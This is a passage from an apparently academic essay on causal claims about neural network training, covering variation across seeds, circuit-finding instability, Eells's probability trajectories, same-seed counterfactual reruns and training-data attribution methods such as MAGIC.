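| 3 | 0.479 | 0.098 and 0.977 | 5 of 15 |
| 5 | 0.768 | 0.175 and 0.997 | 14 of 15 |
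| 8 | 0.858 | 0.432 and 1.000 | 13 of 15 |
| 12 | 0.962 | 0.570 and 1.000 | 15 of 15 |
| 16 | 0.879 | 0.469 and 1.000 | 14 of 15 |

The mean rises with redundancy up to 12 copies and then drops. One seed accounts for about nine-tenths of the drop.

Results are much less consistent within single settings. In 13 of the 25 settings, the three seeds' scores span more than 0.3, and in eight they fall on both sides of 0.5. The widest spread occurred with three copies and a typical distance of eight statements, where the scores were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. Someone who had trained only the first of these networks would have concluded that such data makes networks favour repeated values (p ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴), but would have concluded the opposite after training only the third (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸⁸).

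Testing more documents wouldn't have exposed the problem. Those p-values reflect how reliably the documents measure one network, which they already did well, with a standard error of at most 0.025. The uncertainty about the recipe comes from differences between seeds, which can't be estimated from one network. When Liao and Liang repeated a run with the same seed, the training losses matched to every recorded digit, so numerical noise wasn't the cause.

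Other settings gave very consistent results. With 12 copies and a typical distance of five, the scores were 0.997, 0.995 and 1.000. But three agreeing runs give a lower bound of only 0.37 on the rate at which that setting produces networks that favour rare values. Pooling the five distances gives 15 agreeing runs out of 15 and a bound of 0.82, but this bound applies to the average rate across distances. It also assumes that the 15 runs are independent, which would be doubtful if each seed gave the same initial weights in every setting.

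Liao and Liang conclude that "the corpus fixes when a mechanism appears, not which one." The evidence on timing is good. Many of the networks began with a shortcut, copying whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end, before they learned to look up the right attribute. The average step at which they learned this, calculated separately for each seed, fell in ranges that don't overlap: 4,220 to 6,100 with three copies, 1,740 to 2,660 with five, and 740 to 1,180 with eight.

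The second half of the conclusion is right about a single network but too strong about the recipe. With three copies, five of the 15 networks favoured rare values, and with 12 copies all 15 did. So the data affected which kind of network was likely to result, even though it often didn't determine the result of a single run.

It is less clear whether redundancy itself has this effect. Documents with more copies of the old value have less room for other attributes. Those with 12 copies have about 11 attributes in total, compared with 28 for those with three copies. When Liao and Liang shortened low-redundancy documents to match the number of attributes, the gap in rarity scores between low and high redundancy shrank by 85–97%. Matching the number with the length fixed gave conflicting results. The experiment therefore supports a general claim about the data settings as a whole better than one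 about repetition alone. Similarly, an optimizer comparison with different learning rates supports a claim about the complete recipes better than one about the optimizers alone.

Comparing documents within each network avoids some of this trouble, because the seed and the training data are the same. Liao and Liang grouped each network's test documents by how many copies of the old value they contained. In 65 of the 75 networks, documents with more copies produced a stronger response in whichever direction that network already responded. They interpret this as the data statistic setting the strength of the response and the run setting its direction.

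Their tallies also depend on when they tested the networks. Shortly before learning to look up values, 32 of the 75 networks had rarity scores below 0.2, which would have looked like a clear preference for repeated values. Some of the final scores may not have settled. Rerunning the same seeds with a training schedule twice as long changed the score by up to 0.55, so part of the spread between seeds may reflect unfinished training.

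Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise. That's reasonable for a general claim about a recipe, which is about an average over seeds. But the average of 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977 is about 0.52, which would be a poor estimate for two of the three networks.

### When two runs have the same mechanism

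As with Clock and Pizza, whether two runs have the same mechanism depends on how much detail we use to describe the mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) show how much this choice can change the number of mechanisms we count. They devised six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence. The other two look for duplicates by counting.

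Sun and Toneva then built 100 transformers for each algorithm, with different architectures and weights, and tested whether internal representations alone could distinguish the algorithms. The test creates variants of two networks by changing parts that don't matter to the task, then checks whether each network resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other network. A score near 1 means the test can't tell the two apart. Scores were high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 across the four sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting.

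The 600 networks have two mechanisms at a coarse level and six at a finer one. If 100 runs of a recipe gave 25 networks for each of the four sorting algorithms, the recipe would have a 100% rate of producing a sorting mechanism and a 25% rate of producing any particular one. It's best to choose the level before counting, because otherwise an experimenter who wants a stable result can keep merging categories until they get one. Some level is necessary, according to Sun and Toneva, who found that doing without one leads to pathological definitions of equivalence.

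The parentheses experiment shows the same problem in networks that learned their own solutions. Among networks with heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings, 81% had only what Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both. Violation-detecting heads helped networks apply the nesting rule, while sign-matching heads worked against it. A count of "networks that follow the nesting rule" therefore combines networks whose heads have opposite effects. That's fine for predicting which strings a network will accept, but a claim about how recipes produce a particular circuit requires counting networks with different heads separately.

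Even a head's type isn't entirely stable, since a quarter of the sign-matching heads behaved like violation-detecting heads on the test strings. We should also expect individual attention patterns to vary a lot. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) showed that many different patterns can achieve nearly optimal loss on languages of nested brackets, and that many of them have no obvious interpretation.

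### Differences between networks and differences between analyses

Suppose an experimenter chooses a level of detail, extracts one circuit from each of ten networks and gets ten different circuits. The recipe may have produced ten different mechanisms, but the method for finding circuits might also have given ten different answers if run ten times on the same network.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this kind of instability. The researchers used five Pythia models and five selections of input tokens, which differed in how common the tokens were in the training data. For each combination of model and selection, they extracted three circuits for a simple copying task, 75 in total. Repeated extractions gave different circuits even when the model and the selection stayed the same.

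These differences had little to do with how the models worked. Connections found with common tokens also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most selections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers concluded that the method picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time. When they ran the same tests on small transformers that did use different components for two rules, the tests detected the difference, so insensitive tests alone don't explain the negative result for the copying task.

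The choice of examples can have a similar effect. When Baherwani and colleagues identified the 16 most important heads for different prompts of one copying task, the overlap within a single network averaged only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical sets and chance would give about 0.05. In one network it was 0.067. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes the more general problem that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change the circuit a method finds.

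Their remedy is to run the method many times, randomly deleting some of the examples each time, and to let the resulting circuits vote on each component. A component stays in only if it appears in nearly all of them and is ruled out only if it appears in almost none. Otherwise the method abstains. If each example has a probability d of deletion, and a decision needs more than a share t of the votes, the decision provably survives any r changes to the examples, where

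r = ⌊log(1.5 − t) / log d⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 0.9 and t = 0.95, for instance, r is 5. The guarantee holds with a confidence level that the user chooses, since the votes come from a finite sample. On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than the usual ones, with equal or better accuracy.

A stable answer isn't necessarily the only correct one. If a network has two interchangeable pathways, a method might consistently identify the same one, then consistently identify the other in a second network that works in exactly the same way.

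Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into simpler features, add another source of randomness. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that sparse autoencoders with different initial weights can learn different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists this instability among the method's failure modes. An experimenter who trains one autoencoder for each network can't tell whether a difference in features comes from the network's seed or the autoencoder's.

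Repeating the analysis as well as the training makes it possible to separate differences between runs from variation caused by the method of analysis. If the experimenter analyzes run 17 five times, with different examples or different autoencoder seeds, the variation among the five results shows how much the method alone contributes. Differences between run 17 and run 18 are interesting only if they are clearly larger than that variation. The experimenter also can't compare the two runs' circuits by matching attention heads by position, because the third head in one separately trained network might have the same function as the seventh in another.

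Looking for a difference in what the networks do helps more. The test strings in the parentheses experiment separated nesting from counting, and Liao and Liang's edits separated rarity from recency. Such tests can work without finding the same circuit twice, but the experimenter must know in advance which mechanisms are possible, and will still put two mechanisms in the same category if they respond alike to every test.

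Some labeling errors will probably remain, and more runs won't remove them. Suppose the method mislabels 10% of networks with M as N and 10% of those with N as M. Recipe A's rate of M would then appear to be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 instead of 0.8, and recipe B's would appear to be 0.26 instead of 0.2. The difference would shrink from 0.6 to 0.48. A recipe that always produced M would appear to do so only 90% of the time, so its results would wrongly seem to depend partly on chance.

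If the experimenter knows the error rate e, and it is the same in both directions, the true rate is

p = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e),

which for recipe A gives (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8. One could estimate e by trying the method on networks whose mechanism is already known, such as the ones that Sun and Toneva built. But networks built by hand may be easier to classify than trained ones, in which case the estimate of e would be too low and the corrected rates would still be too close to one half.

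## The singular claim as a change in probability during the run

Even if we knew exactly how often recipe A produces M, we wouldn't know why run 17 ended up with M rather than N, because that depends on what happened during the run. Eells's theory of token causation addresses such questions by tracking an outcome's probability over time. Roughly, an event caused the outcome if the outcome became more likely when the event happened and stayed more likely until it occurred.

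### The sliced golf ball

A golfer slices her drive, and the ball flies well to the right of the hole, hits a tree trunk and bounces in for a hole-in-one. Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, credits the example to Deborah Rosen. The slice seems to have caused the hole-in-one, even though slicing a ball makes a hole-in-one less likely. If causes always raise the probability of their effects, then the slice didn't cause it.

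Eells compares the probability of a hole-in-one shortly before the slice with that shortly after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* describes how the probability changes. Until the club meets the ball, the golfer might still hit it squarely, so the ball has a reasonable chance of going in. At the moment of contact, the club is at an odd angle and a hole-in-one is improbable. But the ball then heads for a fortunately placed tree, which makes a hole-in-one more likely than it was before the shot. Eells therefore concludes that the ball went in because of the slice.

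Peressini (2017), in *Causation, Probability, and the Continuity Bind*, gives numbers for an example adapted from Eells, in which a squirrel bumps a badly putted golf ball. Before the bump, the ball has a 25% chance of going in. Balls that squirrels bump go in only 5% of the time, but this one comes off the squirrel heading straight for the cup, with an 80% chance of going in. The 5% figure supports the general claim that such bumps tend to keep balls out, while the rise from 25% to 80% supports the singular claim that this bump caused this ball to go in.

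The same pattern is less convincing in the tree example. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether Eells's probabilities are the most natural ones for Rosen's story, and a ball that hits a tree rarely bounces into the hole. If the probability of the ball going in stayed low until the bounce, Eells would have to say that it went in because of the bounce but despite the slice.

Hitchcock's own solution compares the slice with different alternatives and doesn't involve time. The slice made a hole-in-one more likely than it would have been with no swing at all, but less likely than with a square hit. So "the slice caused the hole-in-one" and "the ball went in despite the slice" can both be true, because the first contrasts the slice with not swinging and the second contrasts it with a square hit.

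### Because of, despite, independently of, autonomously of

A singular claim, unlike a general one, concerns only the background context that actually obtained. For run 17, that context includes a small model, one data mixture and one learning rate. Within it, Eells follows the probability

P(Y | K & W_t)

as the time t increases. Y is the outcome. K contains the causes of Y that don't depend on the event in question. W_t contains whatever has happened by time t that stems from that event and affects the probability of Y. The resulting curve is the *probability trajectory* of the outcome.

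Let *before* be the probability just before the event, *after* the probability just after it, and *lowest* the lowest value between the event and the outcome. Eells defines four relations, and Peressini gives his formula for the degree of each:

- **Because of:** the probability rises at the event and stays above its earlier value until the outcome occurs. The degree is *lowest* − *before*.
- **Despite:** the probability falls at the event and rises only gradually afterwards. The degree is *before* − *after*.
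- **Independently of:** the probability doesn't change at the event and rises only gradually afterwards. The degree is 1 − |*before* − *after*|.
- **Autonomously of:** the probability rises at the event, but later falls back to its earlier value or below. The degree is *after* − *lowest*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia says the definition of autonomy isn't very intuitive. The definition covers cases in which an event raises the probability of an outcome, the increase fades, and the outcome happens anyway.

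### Restarting run 17

We can measure a probability trajectory with a *branching experiment*, which restarts training many times from one checkpoint with fresh randomness. The probability of M at that checkpoint is the share of these continuations that end in M. Run 17 would repeat exactly with the same seed and calculations, so these probabilities describe what happens when someone redraws the randomness after the checkpoint.

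Suppose that 55% of continuations from the checkpoint just before step 5,000 end in M. At step 5,000, run 17 happens to draw a certain batch, and 80% of continuations from the next checkpoint end in M. The share never drops below 75% after that. By Eells's definition, M arose because of the batch, to degree 0.20.

The table changes the numbers to illustrate the other relations. In every row, run 17 ends with M.

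| Before the batch | Just after it | Lowest point afterwards | M arose | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.75 | because of the batch | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | despite the batch | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | independently of the batch | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 | autonomously of the batch | 0.40 |

In the second row, the batch made N more likely than M, and the share of continuations with M then rose gradually as training continued. An account of run 17 that listed this batch among the causes of M would be wrong, because the batch made M less likely.

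The probability of M may reach 1 long before anyone can find M in the network. If every continuation from step 12,000 ends in M, the probability is 1 by that step, even if the network still computes its answers in some other way.

To get a useful trajectory from a branching experiment, the experimenter has to depart from Eells's theory by redrawing the later batches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his background context includes independent causes that come after the event as well as before it. The later batches in run 17 are such causes, because the seed determined the data order in advance. But if they stayed fixed, nothing after step 5,000 would be random, and the probability of M after the batch would always be 1. No batch could then lower it, so M could never arise despite anything.

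The method also needs many continuations. With 100 from each checkpoint, the difference between 0.55 and 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06. With ten from each, the standard error is about 0.20, nearly as large as the difference. The lowest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too low. If the true share stayed at 0.80 and someone measured it at 20 later checkpoints with 100 continuations each, the lowest estimate would average about 0.72, which would make the batch's effect look weaker than it was.

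A jump in probability also doesn't show which feature of the batch mattered. In *Token-level probabilistic causation*, Eells analyzes claims of the form "x's being of type X caused y's being of type Y". The batch at step 5,000 might have unusually many long examples and unusually many rare symbols. To find out which of these mattered, an experimenter could branch the run again with substitute batches that share only one of the two features.

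### How often a model admits failure

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports branching experiments on language models. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model samples its answers at random, so chance affects every training step.

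In the main task, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. Feng and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that end by admitting failure. Then they gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers but not admissions of failure. They wanted to know how often the model would still admit failure.

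They repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times with different seeds. The share of problems solved varied only from 0.340 to 0.490, but the share of failures that the model admitted varied from 0.257 to 0.903. The standard deviation was 3.9 times as large for admissions as for solutions. The test used 20 problems that the starting model had failed and admitted failing, but choosing them this way didn't create the spread, because the rate of admission also ranged from 0.13 to 0.93 on a broader set of 100 problems.

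These differences developed gradually. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 0.061 at step 15, 0.139 at step 150 and 0.185 at step 300. A run's rank at step 150 correlated only weakly with its final rank (0.14), which suggests that later events mattered a great deal.

To test this directly, Feng and colleagues restored the complete state of a run at step 150, kept the order of the remaining problems, and changed only the randomness in the model's future answers. Ten continuations from this state ended with admission rates from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, four of which tracked a neutral codeword that the model had learned in place of an admission. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 0.10. Ten continuations from step 150 of another run ended between 0.556 and 0.911, so in that run the model was likely to keep admitting most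 of its failures however its later answers varied.

Branching the first run again at step 240 gave rates of only 0.177 to 0.530. If we call a rate above 0.6 "high", a high rate was clearly possible at step 150, but none of the ten continuations from step 240 reached one. By the same formula as for repeated runs, the chance of a high rate at step 240 was probably below 0.26. Some narrowing of the range is unsurprising, since only 60 steps remained instead of 150. The experiment shows that the outcome was still open at step 150, but it doesn't identify the later event that decided it. Branching at more steps between 150 and 240 would show whether the chance fell gradually or at one particular step.

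Even rounding errors could change the result. Each training step used 32 answers, which a computer can process all at once or in smaller groups. The grouping would make no difference with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the grouping affects the rounding. Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and tried six groupings. Admission rates ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, while the share of problems solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. Five repeats with the same grouping matched exactly.

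This result is awkward for a theory based on trajectories. A rounding error changes the weights so little that, if training continued with fresh randomness, the mix of outcomes would presumably be much the same with or without the error. The trajectory would then show no jump, and Eells would have to say that the outcome arose independently of the rounding. Yet with the seed fixed, the rounding determined whether the model admits most of its failures or few of them.

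Admissions of failure aren't unusual in this respect. In a control experiment, Feng and colleagues put the phrase "Thanks for the question" in a random half of the initial training examples. After reinforcement learning, 20 runs used the phrase between 0% and 90% of the time. In another version, every prompt ended with one of two markers, and the phrase appeared in all the examples with one marker and none with the other. All 20 runs then followed the rule at least 99.3% of the time. The reward didn't depend on the phrase in either version. Feng and colleagues conclude that behaviours vary most when training only weakly determines when they should occur.

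They also reduced the variation by changing the recipe. A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed answers cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089, though the model solved somewhat fewer problems. They then took ten runs trained with the penalty, branched each at step 150, and either kept or removed the penalty. Continuations that kept it varied less than half as much as those that didn't. So a recipe can affect how much later chance events matter, as well as which outcome is more likely. In small tests, some other model families didn't show such large variation.

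The study measures a behaviour, not a mechanism. Its main test for whether a model admits failure searches for phrases such as "unable to find" and "closest". A model that doesn't admit failure may have missed the error or detected it without reporting it, and Feng and colleagues can't tell which. To measure a trajectory for M, someone would have to inspect the mechanism in every continuation.

### Verdicts that depend on small details

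Hitchcock objects that Eells's verdicts depend on details that people ignore when they judge causes. In one of his examples, a push sends a boulder over a cliff, and the boulder kills someone below. On Eells's account, whether the push counts as a cause depends on which way the boulder first teeters. Most people would call the push a cause without asking which way the boulder teetered.

Run 17 has the same problem. If later batches lowered the probability of M from 0.80 to 0.56 before it recovered, M would still have arisen because of the batch at step 5,000, but if they lowered it to 0.54, M would have arisen autonomously of that batch. A hundred continuations would be too few to distinguish the two cases.

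In an example from Hitchcock's later paper, two gunmen shoot at a vase. Each has a 0.5 chance of hitting it, independently of the other. The first bullet hits and the second misses. The second shot raises the probability that the vase will break from 0.5 to 0.75, but it doesn't break the vase.

Eells can agree that the second shot was not a cause if the second bullet has definitely gone off course before the vase breaks. With the first shot held fixed as background, the probability then falls back to 0.5, so the vase broke autonomously of the second shot. But if the second bullet keeps a tiny chance of hitting until the last moment, the probability never falls all the way back, and the second shot counts as a cause to a tiny degree. Hitchcock finds it especially troubling that solutions of this kind need some probabilities to be exactly 0 or 1. Philosophers developed probabilistic theories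 partly to allow for the possibility that nothing is certain.

The objection is weaker for training than for vases. Hardly anyone has firm intuitions about which batch produced a mechanism, as people do about gunmen, so the theory has less to contradict. The sharp line between "because of" and "autonomously of" is still a nuisance. Reporting the probability trajectory with its margins of error would be more informative than reporting only which relation holds.

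### Sudden jumps and gradual changes

Peressini raises a mathematical objection to Eells's definitions, which require the probability to jump at the moment of a cause, so that its values just before and just after differ. Peressini argues that at each of the last instants before the squirrel hits the ball, the positions of the squirrel and the ball are themselves causes of the ball's going in, so the probability should jump at each one. But Eells also requires the probability to stay constant for some short interval before the hit, which it can't do if it jumps throughout that interval.

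Requiring all trajectories to be smooth wouldn't help, because some real ones may not be. For example, a radioactive atom may have a constant chance of decaying until it suddenly decays. Peressini suggests two solutions. One is to keep the probability continuous and look for sudden changes in how fast it rises or falls. The other, which he prefers, is to replace single probabilities with intervals.

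Training avoids the mathematical problem because it has a finite number of steps, so "just before" step 5,000 can mean the checkpoint after step 4,999. But the effect of a single step can be too small to measure in practice. The rise from 0.55 to 0.80 might come from 250 batches that each added 0.001. If the probability never fell back, each batch would count as a cause of M to degree 0.001. Detecting an effect that small would take more than a million continuations from each checkpoint.

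In that case it makes more sense to treat all 250 steps together as the event. Researchers often have to do this, because few projects save a checkpoint after every step. If the nearest checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a difference between them supports a claim about those 1,000 steps, not about any one batch.

### When a cause cuts off a backup

Douglas Ehring's *Preemption and Eells on token causation* (1994) discusses preemption, in which one cause brings about an effect and cuts off a backup that might have done so instead. Preemption is a problem for any theory that relies on changes in probability, because the backup may have been more reliable than the actual cause.

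Suppose run 17 was developing M slowly, with a 0.9 chance of completing it. A batch then started a faster process, which stopped the slow one and had only a 0.7 chance of producing M, but did produce it. The probability of M fell from 0.9 to 0.7 at the batch, so by Eells's definition M arose despite the batch, even though the batch started the process that produced M.

In *Propensity trajectories, preemption, and the identity of events*, Eells (2002) addressed preemption using a particular conception of events and a further thesis about them. The identity of events might matter because, if "M by the fast process" and "M by the slow process" are different events, then the batch raised the probability of the event that occurred from nearly 0 to 0.7.

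Hitchcock discusses a similar move, in which describing the effect more precisely changes the verdict about causation. Barney smokes and spends a lot of time in the sun, and he gets skin cancer. His smoking raised his probability of getting some form of cancer, but not of getting skin cancer, so it didn't cause his cancer. Hitchcock finds the more precise description natural here, but he thinks it would be ad hoc to redescribe the effect in the vase case as a particular pattern of shattering.

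For a trained network, this again depends on the level of detail. A researcher has good reason to count the computations that the fast and slow processes leave behind as different outcomes if those computations differ. If both processes end in the same computation, someone who asks why the network has M may not care how it got there, and dividing M into two outcomes looks like a way to protect the theory.

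### Scheduled steps and whole recipes

The probability of M just before step 5,000 is an average over the batches that might come next. If half of the possible batches would raise it from 0.55 to 0.80, the other half must lower it to 0.30 on average. An event can therefore make the probability jump only if something else could have happened instead.

That is a serious problem for anything a recipe schedules in advance. Suppose that recipe A cuts the learning rate at step 5,000, and that M has a probability of 0.9 with the cut and 0.2 without it. Every continuation from the checkpoint before the cut includes the cut, so the share that end in M is 0.9 both before and after the cut. By Eells's definition, M arose independently of the cut, even though M would have been unlikely without it.

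If the experimenter had tossed a coin to decide whether to make the cut, the probability would have risen from 0.55 to 0.9. If the cut had been 90% likely, it would have risen only from 0.83 to 0.9. The cut does the same thing to the network in all three cases, so the size of the increase depends on how predictable the event was as well as on how much difference it made.

Whole recipes are even harder to assess, because the experimenter fixes the recipe before training starts, so no checkpoint predates it. One could start the trajectory earlier, when the experimenter chose between A and B. If the choice was a coin toss, the probability of M was 0.5 before the toss and 0.8 after it. Suppose the probability's lowest value during run 17 was 0.55, just before step 5,000. Since the probability never fell back to 0.5, M arose because of recipe A, to degree 0.05, the difference between 0.55 and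 0.5.

Now suppose the experimenter was going to choose A with probability 0.9. The probability of M before the choice was then 0.74, and the later fall to 0.55 took it below that value. By Eells's definition, M arose autonomously of recipe A, although every step of run 17 is the same as before. What recipe A did in run 17 plausibly depends on what would have happened in that run if the experimenter had chosen B. It surely doesn't depend on how likely the experimenter was to choose B.

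## The singular claim as a counterfactual about one run

Suppose the experimenter had trained run 17 with recipe B instead of recipe A and changed nothing else. If the network would then have developed N instead of M, M would not have appeared in run 17 but for recipe A. This relation is called *but-for dependence*, and checking for it is a simple test of the singular claim. The result doesn't depend on how likely the experimenter was to choose A.

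Doctors can't carry out this test. David smoked and got lung cancer, and nobody can observe him living the same life without cigarettes. They can compare him with other people, but even an identical twin would differ from him in more than smoking. But an experimenter can repeat run 17 with a different recipe. With the same seed, the new run starts from the same weights and uses the same examples in the same order, so only the recipe differs.

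The method also works for smaller causes. The experimenter can test whether M depended on the batch at step 5,000 by going back to the checkpoint just before it, substituting another batch and keeping all the later ones. The later batches are kept because we want a definite answer here, rather than the probability that a branching experiment estimates by redrawing them.

Same-seed reruns can test whether the scheduled cut in the learning rate mattered, even though it had no effect on the trajectory because it was certain to happen. If run 17 produces N without the cut, M depended on the cut. The rounding errors that Feng and colleagues studied also pass this test, since the outcome changed when only the rounding changed.

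As with general claims, the answer depends on which recipe A is compared with, since M might depend on using A rather than B but not on using A rather than some third recipe.

### The same 100 seeds under both recipes

Suppose the experimenter reruns all 100 recipe A seeds with recipe B. M appears in 20 of the new networks, the same number as before, but now each recipe A network is paired with a recipe B network that has the same seed.

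| | M under B | N under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M under A** | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| **N under A** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Run 17 has M under A, so it belongs in the first row. If its rerun has N, it is one of the 65 runs in which M depended on recipe A. If its rerun has M, it is one of the 15 in which M would have appeared anyway. Before the rerun, the probability that M depended on A in run 17 is 65/80, or about 81% (the probability of necessity). After the rerun, the answer no longer depends on the other 99 seeds.

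Recipe A prevented M in five runs, which developed N under A but would have developed M under B. We would not have learned this from the separate tallies of 80 and 20. So A can be a positive cause of M among small models and still have prevented M in particular ones.

To write this as a formula, let A(s) be 1 if recipe A gives M with seed s and 0 if it gives N, and define B(s) in the same way. The effect of using A rather than B in one run is

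A(s) − B(s),

which is 1 if M depended on A, 0 if the choice made no difference to M, and −1 if A prevented M. The average over the 100 seeds is (65 − 5)/100 = 0.6, which is also the difference between the two rates of M.

### Two questions about training data

Testing one cause takes one rerun, which is manageable for each choice in a recipe but not for each of a million training examples. Data attribution methods try to predict the results of these reruns without doing all of them.

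The usual definition of an example's influence resembles but-for dependence. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the influence of example z on some measurement m of the trained model as

influence of z = m(model trained on all the data) − m(model trained without z).

If m is 1 for a network with M and 0 for a network with N, then an influence of 1 means that M depended on z. But the formula assumes that each dataset produces exactly one model. When training uses random seeds, "the model trained without z" could mean a new model with a fresh seed or the model this particular run would have produced without z.

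Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why the difference matters. Let w be a list of weights, one for each training example, where 1 means that the example counts as usual and 0 means that it doesn't count at all. (These are separate from the network's own weights.) Let f(w) be the measured output after training with those weights, and f̂(w) a method's prediction of it. Averaged over seeds, the squared error of the prediction is

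E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

The first term is the gap between the prediction and the average output, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation between seeds. A method that is given the data but not the seed cannot reduce it.

The same arithmetic applies to recipes. If we score M as 1 and N as 0, the best prediction for a run of recipe B is 0.2. The first term is then zero, but the second is still 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Even if we knew exactly what recipe B does on average, we would still be uncertain about run 17.

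This randomness limits how well attribution methods can score. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, predicted how the losses of image classifiers would change with their training data. On ImageNet, their predictions correlated with the actual losses at about 0.21 at most. They blame both the randomness of retraining and the weaknesses of current methods.

Ilyas and Engstrom's *single-model data attribution* removes the second term by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness. Each choice of w then produces exactly one model, and the question becomes how this model would have turned out with different data.

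Their method, MAGIC, works backwards from the finished network through every step of its training. At each step, it calculates how much a tiny change in an example's weight would have changed the final output, and it adds these amounts up. The total is the slope of f with respect to that weight. MAGIC then assumes that f is roughly a straight line:

f̂(w) = f(1) + Σ (slope for example i) × (wᵢ − 1),

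where f(1) is the output with every example included. Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect is minus its slope.

To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, where earlier methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Some of the gap may arise because the earlier methods were built to predict averages over seeds.

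These results are impressive, but they are about loss, which can change by small amounts. M and N are alternatives, and a network that has M may keep it through many small changes in the data and then switch to N. The slope of that outcome with respect to the data would be zero almost everywhere, so it would not predict the switch. Applying MAGIC to run 17 would require a graded measure, such as how much higher the network scores M's answer than N's on inputs where the two disagree.

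Even for loss, the straight line becomes less accurate as the experimenter removes more data. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights of examples, and many standard recipes aren't smooth enough. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data from those steps. Each output also needs a separate calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

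### From single runs to averages

Averaging the answers to the single-run question over every seed would answer the general one. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that the reverse doesn't work, because a method might predict the average perfectly and still be wrong about a particular model.

Suppose that removing one example turns M into N with ten of the 100 seeds and N into M with ten others. The rate of M doesn't change, so the example has no effect on average. The average effect would also be zero if removing the example changed no run, but here, whether 20 of the runs produced M or N depended on the example.

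Averaging also takes more than one run. If M depended on recipe A in run 17, we can be certain about that run but can infer very little about how often recipe A produces M.

Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate the two questions. They note that examples seen later in training tend to have more influence on the finished model. A method that reshuffles the data before each retraining averages an example's effect over its possible positions, while a method that holds the run fixed measures the effect at the example's actual position. The two methods can therefore rank the same examples differently and both be correct.

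An average can also hide changes in the spread of outcomes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose predicting how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs would change if some data were removed. In a small experiment with one input and one output, they found the data point whose removal changed the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing another point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. They also found images of handwritten digits whose removal made a classifier's outputs more consistent across runs with little change in the average, and confirmed this by retraining.

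When the outcome is either M or N, the distribution adds no information beyond the average. The rate of M, p, determines the whole distribution, including its variance, p(1 − p). The distribution would add information for graded outcomes, such as Liao and Liang's rarity scores.

The distributional approach also helps to explain why earlier researchers found that attribution methods failed to predict the effect of removing a single example and retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that this test "is not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so the difference between any two retrained models is mostly due to chance. If the removal lowered the rate of M from 0.80 to 0.79, an experimenter using fresh seeds would need about 25,000 runs with the example and 25,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the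 change.

### One altered row in a pretraining run

Speck and Shepard (2026) directly tested the effect of a single training example in *Learned, Then Lost*. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from random initial weights, using eight seeds with four runs each.

For each seed, the four runs had bitwise identical weights at step 199 of 9,536. At step 200, three of them had one of the batch's 256 rows of text replaced with a row containing a short inserted passage. One passage was about Jimmie Nicol, who filled in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964, another was about an invented session pianist, and the third was a string of random characters. The fourth run was unaltered.

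The models learned the passages. Fifty steps later, a model that had seen one of the two prose passages predicted it better than a model that had seen the other. The advantage was 0.039 units of loss for the invented passage and 0.044 for the real one, or roughly 4% more probability for each token. It appeared with all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard compared the altered runs with each other because these differed only in the passage, whereas an altered run differed from its twin in the whole row.

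By the end of training, they could no longer detect either advantage, but the null result for the invented passage is more informative. The final test for that passage had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.025, so it would probably have detected an advantage as large as the early one. For the real passage, a difference had to be 0.079, almost twice the early advantage, to have the same chance of being detected, so the early advantage could have survived in full without the test detecting it.

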